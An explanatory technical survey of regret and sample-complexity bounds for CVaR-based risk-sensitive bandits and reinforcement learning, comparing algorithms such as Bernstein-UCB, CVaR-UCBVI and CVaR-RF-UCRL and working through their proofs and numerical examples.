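The tree also differs from the setting of Wang and colleagues' upper bounds, which assume that the rewards are known. Its transitions are fixed and only its rewards are unknown, so an agent that knew the rewards would have nothing to learn. Adding one step and two states fixes this without changing the order of the bound. Each final action then leads to a "success" or "failure" state with an unknown probability, and the agent knows that the success state gives a reward of 1 and the failure state gives 0.

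### Why the shortfall varies so little

A lower bound does not show whether any algorithm can match it. To match the bandit bound, an algorithm must estimate an arm's CVaR from N pulls with an error of about 1/√(τN). An estimate of the expected shortfall can be off by about 1/√N, because it is an average of N numbers between 0 and 1. The formula for CVaR divides the expected shortfall by τ, which seems to increase the error to 1/(τ√N). At τ = 0.01, that is ten times too large, and an agent would need 100 times as many pulls to make up for it.

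The shortfall is much less variable than an arbitrary number between 0 and 1, provided that b is the τ-quantile q. The return is strictly below q with probability at most τ. In every other case the shortfall is zero, and it never exceeds 1, so

Var[(q − R)⁺] ≤ E[((q − R)⁺)²] ≤ P(R < q) ≤ τ.

The standard deviation is therefore at most √τ. The average shortfall over N pulls is off by about √(τ/N), and dividing by τ gives the required 1/√(τN). The argument also holds when returns are not continuous, because a return of exactly q has zero shortfall, however likely it is. At other values of b, the variance can be much larger. For example, if an arm returns 0 or 1 with equal probability and τ = 0.01, the quantile is 0. The shortfall is always zero at b = 0, but its variance is 1/4 at b = 1.

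### Bernstein-UCB

Wang and colleagues' algorithm, Bernstein-UCB, uses this fact in the standard bandit strategy of pulling the arm with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB). The agent loses nothing if that arm is as good as its bound, and otherwise the pull supplies data that lower the bound.

Before each episode, the algorithm computes each arm's average shortfall in past pulls for any given b. It subtracts a bonus that accounts for sampling error,

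√(2τℓ/N) + ℓ/N, where ℓ = log(AK/δ),

divides the result by τ and subtracts that from b. It then maximises over b and pulls the arm with the highest value. The bonus comes from Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average in terms of its variance. The variance is set to its upper limit, τ. Since the bonus is the same for every b, it doesn't affect which b is best. Each arm's score is therefore simply the CVaR of its past rewards plus

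√(2ℓ/(τN)) + ℓ/(τN).

The agent does not need to know an arm's true quantile, because the score is a maximum over b and is therefore at least the value at that quantile. Bernstein's inequality applies there, so with high probability no arm's score falls below its true CVaR.

The other half of the proof shows that the score of the chosen arm is at most slightly too high. This is harder because the b that maximises the score can differ from the true quantile. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any return between 0 and 1, the CVaR of N sampled returns differs from the true CVaR by at most about √(3 log(2/δ)/(τN)) plus a smaller term. Earlier proofs of such inequalities assumed continuous returns. Wang and colleagues avoid this assumption by writing each return as the quantile at level U, where U is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. U is continuous even if the return takes only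 two values, so they can measure how much the worst fraction τ of the sample differs from the returns with U ≤ τ.

After N pulls, an arm's error is of order 1/√(τN). Adding these errors over N pulls gives about 2√(N/τ), and the sum over arms is largest when they share the K pulls equally. The total is of order √(AK/τ). With L = log(AK/δ), the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

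4L√(AK/τ) + 16AL²/τ.

Apart from logarithms, the first term has the same form as the lower bound, but the constants are very different. Regret is at most 1 per episode, so it can't exceed K over K episodes. With two arms and τ = δ = 0.05, this upper bound is larger than K until about 470,000 episodes, at which point the lower bound is 47. Matching bounds show how regret scales with A, K and τ, but in this case they give little information about its size.

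### What earlier methods lost

Tamkin and colleagues proposed two algorithms for the same problem in 2019. Liang (2021) explains the first, CVaR-UCB, and its proof in *Distributionally-Aware Exploration for CVaR Bandits*. CVaR-UCB starts from the fraction of the N past rewards at or below each value. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, all these fractions are within √(log(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true probabilities. The algorithm removes this much probability from the lowest rewards, moves it to the highest possible reward and computes the CVaR of the resulting distribution.

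CVaR-UCB uses a margin of order 1/√N throughout the distribution, although the sampling error of a probability close to τ is only about √(τ/N). The wider margin leads to a regret bound of order √(AK)/τ, which is larger than the lower bound by a factor of 1/√τ. Suppose τ = 0.01 and an arm fails in 1% of its pulls, so its CVaR is 0. CVaR-UCB gives the arm the highest possible score, 1, until the margin drops below 1%. This takes about 18,500 pulls if the logarithm is 3.7 (δ = 0.05). With the same logarithm, the arm's score in Bernstein-UCB falls below 1 after about 1,400 pulls.

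CVaR-UCB can still do well in practice. When the lowest rewards are not much worse than the rest, moving them to the top changes the CVaR far less than in the worst case. Liang and Luo (2023), in *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures*, note that CVaR-UCB outperformed an older algorithm, U-UCB, by an order of magnitude in experiments, although the two had the same regret bound. They prove a tighter bound for CVaR-UCB by measuring how sensitive CVaR is to errors near the observed distribution, instead of over all possible distributions.

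The second algorithm, Brown-UCB, adds a bonus of √(5 log(3/δ)/(τN)) to the CVaR of past rewards. This bonus has the right dependence on τ, but its proof relies on an inequality for continuous rewards, so it doesn't cover the arms in the lower bound, which return only 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues argue that when rewards aren't continuous, the score can fall below the true CVaR, and that the extra term ℓ/(τN) in their own bonus is needed to prevent this.

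For rewards between 0 and 1, Brown-UCB's bonus is large enough even without the continuity assumption used in the proof. Let ℓ now stand for log(3/δ). If τN is at most 5ℓ, the bonus is at least 1, and no CVaR can exceed its estimate by more than 1. If τN is greater than 5ℓ, then ℓ/(τN) is less than 0.45√(ℓ/(τN)). Bernstein's inequality then requires a bonus of less than 1.87√(ℓ/(τN)), and Brown-UCB adds 2.24√(ℓ/(τN)).

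### Hard problems and easy ones

The minimax bound shows that every algorithm has at least this much regret on some problem, but other problems can be easier. The hard problem also changes with K, because x shrinks as K grows, which makes the arms more alike. On a fixed problem, the difference between the arms stays the same, so a good algorithm eventually tells them apart, and its regret then grows only as fast as log K.

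Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020) determined the exact rate in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*. They consider algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of K on every problem. Such an algorithm must pull each inferior arm at least about (log K)/D times. Here D is the smallest KL divergence between the arm's reward distribution and one with a CVaR at least as high as the best arm's. It measures how much evidence a pull gives that the arm is not the best.

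Two problems with the same risk tolerance, τ = 0.01, can need very different amounts of data. In the first, the arms fail 0.9% and 1% of the time, so their CVaRs are 0.1 and 0. D is about 0.000054, and the agent must pull the inferior arm about 18,500 log K times. In the second, the arms fail 0.1% and 20% of the time, so their CVaRs are 0.9 and 0. D is about 0.88, and about 1.1 log K pulls are enough. Multiplying the number of pulls by the CVaR gap gives a regret of about 1,850 log K in the first problem and about log K in the second. The second problem needs less data because its inferior arm fails so often that the agent hardly needs to examine the arm's tail.

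Baudry and colleagues also give algorithms that attain this rate, whereas earlier UCB methods had bounds that grow like A log K/(τ²Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap. Their algorithms use Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a random but plausible reward distribution for each arm and picks the arm whose draw has the highest CVaR. For arms with a known, finite set of possible rewards, the agent draws the probabilities of those rewards. For continuous rewards with a known upper limit, it puts random weights on the rewards it has seen and on that limit. In a simulation of choosing maize planting dates, both versions outperformed U-UCB and CVaR-UCB.

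Recent work extends these results to other rewards and risk measures. *Preference-centric Bandits* (2025) extends the best known CVaR rate, an average regret of order (log K)/K per episode, from bounded rewards to sub-Gaussian ones, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Chang (2026) proves in *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* that a version of Thompson sampling attains the exact rate for such rewards, and for any risk measure that varies continuously with the distribution. The theorem requires each reward to have a bounded density, which excludes arms that return 0 or 1, the hard cases of the minimax bound. The finite-reward algorithm of Baudry and colleagues covers those arms. Both results apply in the limit of large K, and how many episodes it takes to get near that limit remains unknown.

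In a favourable problem, a small τ can increase the sample complexity without increasing the regret. Pulling the best arm adds no regret, however many pulls the agent needs to learn about that arm's tail. Those pulls do count towards the sample complexity, which is the number of pulls the agent needs to name the best arm with error probability at most δ. In the second problem above, the agent must rule out the possibility that the arm with a 0.1% failure rate really fails 1% of the time, which would lower its CVaR to 0. Each pull gives evidence of about 0.0067 against this, so the agent needs about 150 log(1/δ) pulls of the better arm. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja, 2020) gives an algorithm whose expected number of pulls matches the lower bound for this task as δ approaches 0, even when the rewards have heavy tails.

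## How many episodes suffice in a tabular problem?

In a bandit, the agent can judge an arm by the returns it has seen from that arm. An MDP has far too many policies to try each one, so the agent estimates the transition probabilities and uses them to predict each policy's CVaR. With S states and A actions, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(SAK/τ). Between 2022 and 2026, researchers lowered the upper bound from √(S³AHK)/τ to that order, but the two bounds match only when K is extremely large.

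### Optimism through an imaginary state

In *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bastani, Shen and colleagues proved the first regret bound for CVaR in an MDP. Their theorem covers any objective that is a suitably smooth weighted average of the return's quantiles. CVaR is the case that gives equal weight to all quantiles below τ and none to the rest.

Their algorithm adds an imaginary state in which the agent earns the maximum reward at every remaining step. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from past data. It then lowers each estimate by a margin of about 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state, and adds the removed probability to the imaginary state. Suppose the delivery robot took one exit 100 times, arriving 90 times at junction 12 and 10 times at junction 13. With a margin of 0.05, the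 modified model has probabilities of 0.85 for junction 12, 0.05 for junction 13 and 0.10 for the imaginary state. In this model, an exit the robot has never tried leads straight to the imaginary state. The algorithm also shifts the estimated reward distributions towards the maximum.

The agent computes the policy with the highest CVaR in this modified MDP and plays it for one episode. With high probability, every policy's CVaR in the modified MDP is at least as high as its true CVaR. If the chosen policy is worse than predicted, playing it provides data that correct the prediction, just as pulling an overestimated arm does in a bandit problem.

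To get from errors in the return distribution to errors in CVaR, Bastani and colleagues rewrite the objective. For returns between 0 and 1, with F(x) the probability of a return of at most x, their formula becomes

CVaR(R) = 1 − ∫ min{F(x)/τ, 1} dx, integrated from x = 0 to 1.

If the values of F for two return distributions differ by at most ε everywhere, their CVaRs therefore differ by at most ε/τ. This step does not require continuity, but it introduces a full factor of 1/τ, as the uniform margin of CVaR-UCB did for bandits.

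After rescaling to returns between 0 and 1, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

Regret(K) ≤ (4S/τ) √(5SAHK log(4SAK/δ)),

which is of order √(S³AHK)/τ. (The paper's introduction prints a looser rate.) The dependence on S is worse than necessary. Taking a margin of 1/√N from each of up to S next states removes up to S/√N in total, while the estimated distribution as a whole is off by only about √(S/N). Planning needs even less than the whole distribution. It needs one number, the average value of the next state, and the error in that number is about 1/√N. Bastani and colleagues thought that a more careful treatment could remove the extra factor of S.

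The algorithm was tested on a small frozen lake that the agent can cross by four paths of equal length. One path gives a reward of 6 with probability 0.729 and nothing if the agent falls into a hole, and another gives 4 with probability 0.81. The first has the highest mean reward of the four, but at τ = 0.33 its CVaR is only 1.07, against 1.70 for the second. Regret kept growing for an agent that maximised the mean, and also for one that always played the policy with the best estimated CVaR without allowing for uncertainty. The optimistic agent settled on the best policy within 40 episodes.

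The theorem guarantees far less than this. Even for a map of ten squares, with four moves and five steps per episode, its bound at τ = 0.33 and δ = 0.05 exceeds K, and so guarantees nothing, until K reaches about 400 million.

### CVaR-UCBVI step by step

Wang and colleagues add optimism to the values and leave the estimated transitions unchanged. Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, adapts UCBVI, the 2017 method of Azar, Osband and Munos for maximising the mean. It works in the augmented MDP, where the state includes the remaining budget b, and each episode follows the same five steps.

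1. **Count.** Let N(s, a) be the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, at any step of any earlier episode, and N(s, a, s′) the number of times this led to s′.
2. **Estimate the transitions.** Set P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′)/N(s, a).
3. **Plan backwards.** Start from V̂_{H+1}(s, b) = b⁺. For h = H, …, 1, compute
 Û_h(s, b, a) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) E[V̂_{h+1}(s′, b − r)] − bonus,
 V̂_h(s, b) = max{ min over a of Û_h(s, b, a), 0 },
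 where the sum runs over next states s′ and the expectation over the reward r.
4. **Choose a starting budget.** Pick the b̂ between 0 and 1 that maximises the score b − V̂₁(s₁, b)/τ.
5. **Roll out.** Start the real episode with budget b̂, take the action with the lowest Û_h at each step, subtract each reward from the budget, and record the transitions.

V̂ estimates a shortfall, which the agent wants to keep small. Subtracting a bonus therefore makes an action look better than the data suggest, and a rarely tried action gets the largest bonus. The simpler of the two bonuses comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of numbers between 0 and 1 without using their variance:

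bonus = √(L/N(s, a)), where L = log(HSAK/δ).

For the delivery robot, with 10,000 episodes of 50 steps and δ = 0.05, L is about 22.8. The bonus for an exit falls to 0.1 only after 2,280 visits. The score divides the shortfall by τ, so at τ = 0.05 a bonus of 0.1 can raise the score by 2, twice the range of returns. As long as the bonuses along a route exceed its estimated shortfall even at b = 1, the route gets the highest possible score, 1, and the robot keeps trying it.

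### From bonuses to regret

The proof first shows that the estimated shortfall V̂ never exceeds the true shortfall V. The bonus only has to cover the difference between the average of V_{h+1} under the estimated transitions and its average under the true transitions. V_{h+1} does not depend on the data and lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. If V̂_{h+1} is at most V_{h+1} for every state and budget, the same holds one step earlier, and so on back to the first step. The highest score is therefore at least CVaR*.

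Let W_k be the amount by which the algorithm underestimates the expected shortfall of the policy that it plays in episode k, starting from the budget b̂_k that it chose. The policy's true CVaR is a maximum over budgets, so it is at least the value at b̂_k. That value is exactly W_k/τ below the score, and the score is at least CVaR*. Hence

CVaR* − CVaR(π_k) ≤ W_k/τ.

It remains to add up the W_k. Each one is at most a constant times the sum of the bonuses that the policy is expected to meet during the episode, plus a correction. The policy meets those bonuses at the state-action pairs it really visits, and more visits to a pair mean a smaller bonus there. By the same counting as for bandit arms, the bonuses for HK visits to SA pairs add up to at most about 2√(SAHK), apart from the logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting theorem gives

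Regret(K) ≤ 4eL√(SAHK)/τ + 10eL²S²AH/τ.

Compared with the bound of Bastani and colleagues, the leading term is smaller by a factor of S.

The S² term arises because the algorithm computes V̂ from the same data as P̂, so Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed function doesn't cover the difference between V̂ and V. Wang and colleagues bound the extra error at each step by 2HSL/N plus a fraction 1/H of the underestimate at the next step. Over H steps, these fractions compound to a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than e. The 2HSL/N terms add up to the order of S²AH and grow only logarithmically with K.

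The counting argument needs a small correction. Wang and colleagues add up the bonuses as if the agent updated its counts after every visit, but it updates them only between episodes, so it can visit a new pair up to H times while the bonus stays at its initial size. Each bonus can be capped at 1, so visits to pairs whose counts have not yet reached H add at most about 2SAH in total. This is no larger in order than S²AH, so the bound keeps its form with slightly larger constants.

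### How the law of total variance removes the horizon

The Hoeffding bonus allows for the expected final shortfall to swing between 0 and 1 at each of the H steps. It can't swing that much at every step, because all the steps contribute to a single final shortfall between 0 and 1. The expected final shortfall, given the current state and budget, can change after each step. By the law of total variance, the variance of the final shortfall equals the sum, over steps, of the average variance of these changes.

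The two-step case in which the agent gambles only after a first reward of 0 shows how the variances add up. With a starting budget of 0.6, the final shortfall is 0 with probability ½, and 0.2 or 0.6 with probability ¼ each, so its variance is 0.06. After the first reward, the forecast becomes 0.4 or 0 with equal probability, with variance 0.04. At the second step, the forecast changes only if the agent gambles, which happens half the time. It then moves from 0.4 to 0.2 or 0.6, with variance 0.04, so this step contributes the remaining 0.02.

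CVaR-UCBVI can exploit this with a bonus based on Bernstein's inequality, whose main part is

√(2L · Var/N(s, a)),

where Var is the variance, over the estimated next states, of the estimated shortfall from the next step onwards. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √(Var/N) over all visits is at most the square root of (Σ 1/N)(Σ Var). The visits to one pair contribute about 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … to Σ 1/N, so this sum is about SA times a logarithm. If each variance could be as large as 1, Σ Var would be HK. The law of total variance limits it to 1 per episode and therefore to K in total. The leading term falls from √(SAHK)/τ to √(SAK)/τ:

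Regret(K) ≤ 10eL√(SAK)/τ + ξ/τ,

where ξ is of order SAHK^(1/4) + S²AH, apart from logarithms. At τ = 1 the leading term matches the best possible rate for maximising the mean.

The K^(1/4) term arises because the algorithm doesn't know the variance. The law of total variance applies to the policy's true shortfall, but the algorithm has only estimates of it. It therefore runs a second backward recursion that adds the bonus instead of subtracting it. The true smallest shortfall lies between the resulting upper estimate and the lower estimate from the first recursion. The bonus includes an extra part proportional to the typical gap between these estimates, divided by √N. The gap shrinks as data accumulate, so the sum of these extra parts grows like K^(1/4) instead of √K.

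Unlike the Hoeffding bonus, the Bernstein bonus depends on the remaining budget b. When b is small, the shortfall can only be small, so its variance and the bonus are small. This dependence on b allows a better rate in τ.

### A condition that rules out success and failure

The bound √(SAK)/τ is larger than the lower bound by a factor of 1/√τ. The proof bounds the variance of the final shortfall by 1, but at the τ-quantile of the return this variance is at most τ. If Σ Var were about Kτ instead of K, the leading term would be √(τSAK)/τ = √(SAK/τ), which matches the lower bound. This is hard to show because b̂ maximises an estimated score and need not be the τ-quantile of the return of the policy the agent plays.

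Wang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the return of every policy, from every starting budget, has a probability density of at least p_min. For a fixed policy, the second derivative of b − E[(b − R)⁺]/τ with respect to b is minus the density at b, divided by τ. A density bounded below therefore gives this curve a definite peak, and a budget far from the peak has a clearly lower value. The squared distance between b̂ and the quantile is then at most 2W_k/p_min, which limits the variance to 2τ + 4W_k/p_min. The resulting bound is

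Regret(K) ≤ 12eL√(SAK/τ) + ξ/(τ√p_min).

Many ordinary problems violate the assumption. The return has no density when a task ends in success or failure with a return of 1 or 0, when the possible rewards form a finite set, or when a safe action always returns 0.9. The hard problems used to prove the lower bound also have returns of 0 or 1, so the upper and lower bounds agreed in form but applied to different problems.

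The assumption is even more restrictive when τ is small. Under it, every policy returns less than x with probability at least p_min·x, for each x between 0 and 1. The τ-quantile is then at most τ/p_min, and the CVaR is at most τ/(2p_min). With τ = 0.01 and p_min = 0.5, no policy can have a CVaR above 0.01. A policy can reach a CVaR of 0.5 at this tolerance only if p_min is at most 0.01. So when τ is small, the assumption rules out policies with a high CVaR unless p_min is tiny, and a tiny p_min makes the lower-order terms larger.

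Wang and colleagues defend the condition as standard for estimating quantiles. If a return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its median by their definition is 0, but the median of a sample is 1 about half the time, however large the sample. They prove that no other estimator can solve this problem reliably either. But an agent can achieve a high CVaR without identifying the quantile, as their bandit algorithm shows. They left open whether a proof for MDPs could work without the condition.

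### Using a budget of zero

In August 2026, Chen found such a proof for the same algorithm with the same Bernstein bonus. The proof's key step compares the chosen budget with a starting budget of 0.

Rewards are nonnegative, so no return can fall short of 0, and the true shortfall for b = 0 is zero. The estimate V̂₁(s₁, 0) is never negative and, with high probability, never above the true value, so it is zero too. A starting budget of 0 therefore has a score of 0. Since b̂ maximises the score,

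b̂ − V̂₁(s₁, b̂)/τ ≥ 0, and so V̂₁(s₁, b̂) ≤ τb̂ ≤ τ.

Let Y be the shortfall in the real episode. Its mean is the estimate plus the underestimate W_k, so it is at most τ + W_k. Y lies between 0 and 1, which means that Y² is at most Y. Therefore

Var(Y) ≤ E[Y²] ≤ E[Y] ≤ τ + W_k.

The total variance over K episodes is then at most Kτ + Σ W_k. The argument could become circular here, because the purpose of the proof is to bound Σ W_k. Chen avoids this by first using a cruder bound on Σ W_k that ignores variances and is of order √(SAHK) + S²AH. For a fixed τ, this grows more slowly than Kτ. Substituting the total variance into the earlier argument gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

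Regret(K) ≤ 25L√(SAK/τ) + 300L²SAHK^(1/4)/τ + 400L³S²AH/τ,

where L is the same logarithm as before, or 1 if that is larger.

If a return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the variance of its shortfall at τ = 0.01 and b = 1 is ¼, which is 25 times τ. The true value of b − E[(b − R)⁺]/τ is 1 − 0.5/0.01 = −49 at b = 1 and 0 at b = 0. The algorithm could therefore choose b = 1 only if it estimated a shortfall of at most 0.01 when the true one is 0.5. W_k would then be at least 0.49, more than enough to cover the variance.

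The proof controls the average size of the shortfall instead of the probability that the return is at or below b̂. That probability can be close to 1 if most episodes return exactly b̂, but those episodes have no shortfall. The proof also works when many budgets are optimal, as in the earlier example of a return that is 0 with probability exactly τ and 1 otherwise. The variance of the shortfall in that example is b²τ(1 − τ), which is at most τ.

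The result also simplifies the analysis of the version that rounds rewards to a grid. Rounded returns take finitely many values, so they cannot have a density. Wang and colleagues therefore imposed their density condition on the returns before rounding and added another term to the bound. Chen needs neither the condition nor the extra term, although the regret from rounding remains. The same comparison with a budget of 0 also removes the density condition from Wang, Liang and colleagues' reduction for optimized certainty equivalents in the CVaR case.

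Chen's paper is a single-author preprint. Its new argument is only a few lines long and easy to check. The rest comes from the proof by Wang and colleagues, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. Chen restates the parts the theorem needs and raises one constant so that it holds for all problem sizes. An error in the shared part would affect both papers.

### A worked case

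Take a problem with S = 100 states, A = 10 actions, H = 10 steps and τ = 0.01, and ask for an average CVaR gap of at most ε = 0.1. Dividing Chen's bound by K gives three contributions to the average gap. Without constants and logarithms, each falls below ε at a different number of episodes:

- √(SA/(τK)) ≤ ε once K ≥ SA/(τε²) = 10⁷.
- S²AH/(τK) ≤ ε once K ≥ S²AH/(τε) = 10⁹.
- SAH/(τK^(3/4)) ≤ ε once K ≥ (SAH/(τε))^(4/3) ≈ 2 × 10⁹.

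Based on the leading term alone, 10 million episodes would seem to suffice, but the K^(1/4) term raises the number needed for the guarantee to about 2 billion. For the sum of all three contributions to be at most 0.1, K must be about 4 billion.

| Bound | Leading term | Episodes, leading term only | Episodes, all terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | √(S³AHK)/τ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Wang and colleagues, Hoeffding bonus | √(SAHK)/τ | 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
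| Wang and colleagues, Bernstein bonus | √(SAK)/τ | 10⁹ | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Wang and colleagues, Bernstein bonus and density condition | √(SAK/τ) | 10⁷ | at least 4 × 10⁹, more for small p_min |
| Chen, Bernstein bonus, no density condition | √(SAK/τ) | 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁹ |

Chen's bound requires 100 times fewer episodes than the general Bernstein bound if we count only its leading term, but the improvement is less than a factor of two once all terms are included. Replacing the imaginary state with bonuses reduced the number of episodes much more, by a factor of about 8,000, mostly because it removed a factor of S².

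The leading term exceeds the K^(1/4) term only when K is above S²A²H⁴/τ², as Chen notes. Here that is 10¹⁴ episodes, when each term contributes only about 0.00003 to the average gap. At any accuracy a user is likely to want, the lower-order terms therefore determine the guarantee. Halving the risk tolerance τ doubles the number of episodes the leading term requires, but multiplies the number the K^(1/4) term requires by 2^(4/3), or about 2.5.

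Constants and logarithms make the guarantee much weaker still. With the full expression from Chen's theorem and δ = 0.05, the bound on the average gap falls to 0.1 only at about 2 × 10¹⁷ episodes. These figures are sufficient for the worst problem of that size and don't predict how long the algorithm would take on a particular one. The lower-order terms may also come from the method of proof. Constants aside, the lower bound rules out a guarantee much better than the leading term's 10⁷ episodes, but it does not show that billions are necessary.

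### What the guarantee assumes

CVaR-UCBVI requires known reward distributions. Bastani and colleagues estimate them from data, so their weaker bound covers a harder problem. If the distributions are unknown but rewards can take only m values, one can add the latest reward to the state and learn its distribution as part of the transition probabilities. Applying Chen's theorem directly then replaces S with mS. With ten possible rewards, the leading term in the worked case would require 10⁸ episodes instead of 10⁷.

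The transition probabilities must also be the same at every step, because the algorithm pools its counts across steps. If a corridor is usually clear at step 3 and usually blocked at step 8, pooling would average the two probabilities. When the probabilities differ between steps, one can treat each combination of step and state as a separate state, which replaces S with SH. In the worked case the leading term would again require 10⁸ episodes, and the S²AH term would rise from 10⁹ to 10¹¹.

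Finally, rewards must be nonnegative and the return must lie between 0 and 1. The upper limit keeps every shortfall at or below 1. The lower limit matters for Chen's proof, which requires a starting budget that the return is certain to reach. If a task penalises the robot for collisions, some rewards may be negative. Adding a large enough constant to the reward at every step makes them all nonnegative and keeps the ranking of policies the same, because every policy's return rises by the same total. But if a collision carries a penalty of 1 and can happen at any of 10 steps, the constant has to be 1 per step, and the shifted returns can reach 10 or more. Dividing by 10 to restore the scale turns a target accuracy of 0.1 into 0.01, and the leading term then requires 100 times as many episodes.

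## What changes if the agent can sample freely, or explores before it knows the reward?

CVaR-UCBVI receives the rewards before its first episode, so it can ignore parts of the problem that can't matter. The owner of a delivery robot might instead want the robot to map the building once, before the owner decides which deliveries to reward and which collisions to penalise. In reward-free exploration, the agent first collects episodes without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the recorded data alone. Jin and colleagues introduced this setting for the mean in 2020, and *Risk-Sensitive Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Ni, Liu and Lai, 2024) extended it to CVaR. The 2024 paper bounds sample complexity, not regret.

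### Exploring without a reward

Their algorithm, CVaR-RF-UCRL, keeps a number E_h(s, a) for every step, state and action. It is an upper limit on the error in the estimated shortfall from that point on:

E_h(s, a) = min{ H, H√(2β/N) + Σ P̂_h(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of E_{h+1}(s′, a′) },

with E_{H+1} = 0. N is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s at step h, and β is a threshold discussed below. The square root covers the error in this transition, and the sum carries back the errors from later steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no shortfall exceeds H.

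The formula for E doesn't depend on the reward, budget or policy, so the same values of E apply to all of them. In each episode the agent takes the actions with the largest E, which leads it towards the parts of the problem it knows least about. It stops when E at the starting state falls to ετ/3. CVaR divides the shortfall by τ, so every policy's estimated CVaR is then within ε/3 of its true value, whatever the reward. Choosing a policy from these estimates can lose up to 2ε/3, because the best policy may be underestimated by ε/3 and the chosen one overestimated by ε/3. The remaining ε/3 of the allowed error ε is for approximations in planning.

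Since τ appears only in the stopping rule, data collected for one risk tolerance can also be used for any larger one. A robot that has explored for τ = 0.01 can later use the same data to plan for τ = 0.05 or to maximise the mean return.

The number of episodes follows from adding up the error limits, much as in a regret proof. Over K episodes they total at most about H²√(SAβK). Each is at least ετ/3 until the agent stops, so K is at most of order SAH⁴β/(τ²ε²). As β grows in proportion to S, the bound is

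Õ(S²AH⁴/(τ²ε²)).

### Where the extra factor of S comes from

An agent that explores before it knows the reward must collect data that gives accurate averages over the next states for every value function a reward could produce, whereas an agent that knows the reward needs an accurate average only for the optimal value V_{h+1}.

Suppose an exit leads to each of 100 junctions with probability 0.01, and the robot has taken it 10,000 times. For 50 junctions picked beforehand, the estimate of their combined probability is typically off by about 0.005. But a later reward might be placed on exactly the junctions whose probabilities the robot overestimated. The errors then add up instead of cancelling, and the combined error is about 0.04. Reducing it to 0.005 would take 64 times as many visits, and this multiple grows in proportion to S. The threshold β accounts for these combined errors by limiting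 the error in the whole next-state distribution.

A lower bound shows that the factor is unavoidable if the data must serve any number of rewards, each possibly chosen after seeing the earlier results. Jin and colleagues had proved that this takes of order S²AH²/ε² episodes for the mean. Ni and colleagues put such a problem behind a random entrance. From a new starting state, the agent enters the hard problem with probability τ. Otherwise it goes to a waiting state that pays 1 at every step, the highest possible reward. The worst fraction τ of episodes are then the ones that enter the hard problem, so the CVaR equals the mean return inside it. Only a fraction τ of episodes provide useful data, which raises the lower bound to

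Ω(S²AH²/(τε²)).

The upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of H²/τ, which is 10,000 for H = 10 and τ = 0.01. Ni and colleagues call their algorithm nearly optimal, but this holds only if one treats H and τ as constants.

Part of the gap probably comes from the proof, which allows the shortfall to vary over its full range. The variance-based bonus of CVaR-UCBVI saves one factor of H and, at suitable budgets, one factor of 1/τ. Ni and colleagues suggest the same remedy here, but expect the saving in τ to require a continuity assumption. Chen's comparison with a starting budget of 0 suggests that this assumption might be unnecessary, because the planner's chosen budget also has an estimated shortfall of at most τ times that budget. The exploration rule would have to change too, since E treats all policies and budgets alike, including those with a large variance. The other factor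 of H may be unavoidable when transition probabilities can differ between steps, as the upper bound allows.

### Planning, and a test on a grid

Planning applies the backward recursion over states and remaining budgets to the estimated transition probabilities. It needs no bonus, because exploration is over. Ni and colleagues round rewards to multiples of ετ/(3H) and give a running time of order S²AH³/(τ²ε²), but the method can run faster. Rounding loses at most H times the grid spacing in CVaR, so a spacing of ε/(3H) is fine enough. The rewards are also deterministic in this setting, so the recursion doesn't need to average over them. With both changes, the running time is of order S²AH³/ε.

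An experiment tested the method on a 21 × 21 grid, with 20 steps per episode and moves that go in the intended direction 95% of the time. The agent collected 30,000 transitions, or 1,500 episodes, and then planned for two different rewards. With τ = 0.05 and a target accuracy of 0.1, its policies had CVaRs 0.05 and 0.023 below those of policies planned with the true transition probabilities. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem's guarantee requires about 5 × 10¹⁵ episodes for this problem.

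However, the test provides little evidence about the exploration rule. With the published threshold, E stays at its cap of H until the agent has taken the same action in the same square at the same step about 2,600 times, which can't happen in 1,500 episodes. Unless the program differed from the published algorithm, all values of E would have stayed equal, and the agent's choices would have depended on how the program broke ties.

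The reported CVaRs don't fit the described task either. The first reward is 1 at a single square, 12 moves from the start, and 0 elsewhere. The agent can't stay on that square, so it can visit it at most five times in a 20-step episode, and in about a third of episodes it slips on the way and loses at least one visit. The worst 5% of episodes therefore can't average more than 4, but the reported values are 4.308 and 4.258. The second reward is 0.5 on most squares, so the return should be about 10, but the reported CVaRs are below 2.

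### Sampling from a simulator

A generative model is a simulator that the agent can query at any state, action and step without getting there first. Chávez and Li draw n samples for each combination, estimate the transition probabilities and plan in the estimated model. This takes SATn queries, where T is the number of stages and corresponds to H.

Their bounds depend on L, the most that the risk function f_θ can change when the total cost changes by 1. With costs between 0 and 1 at each stage, the number of queries is of order SAT³L²/ε² for evaluating a given policy and SAT⁴L²/ε² for finding a near-optimal one. For CVaR, f_θ(z) = θ + (z − θ)⁺/τ, which has a slope of either 0 or 1/τ. Setting L = 1/τ gives

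SAT³/(τ²ε²) for evaluation and SAT⁴/(τ²ε²) for optimisation,

apart from logarithms. At τ = 1 these match the best possible rates for the mean.

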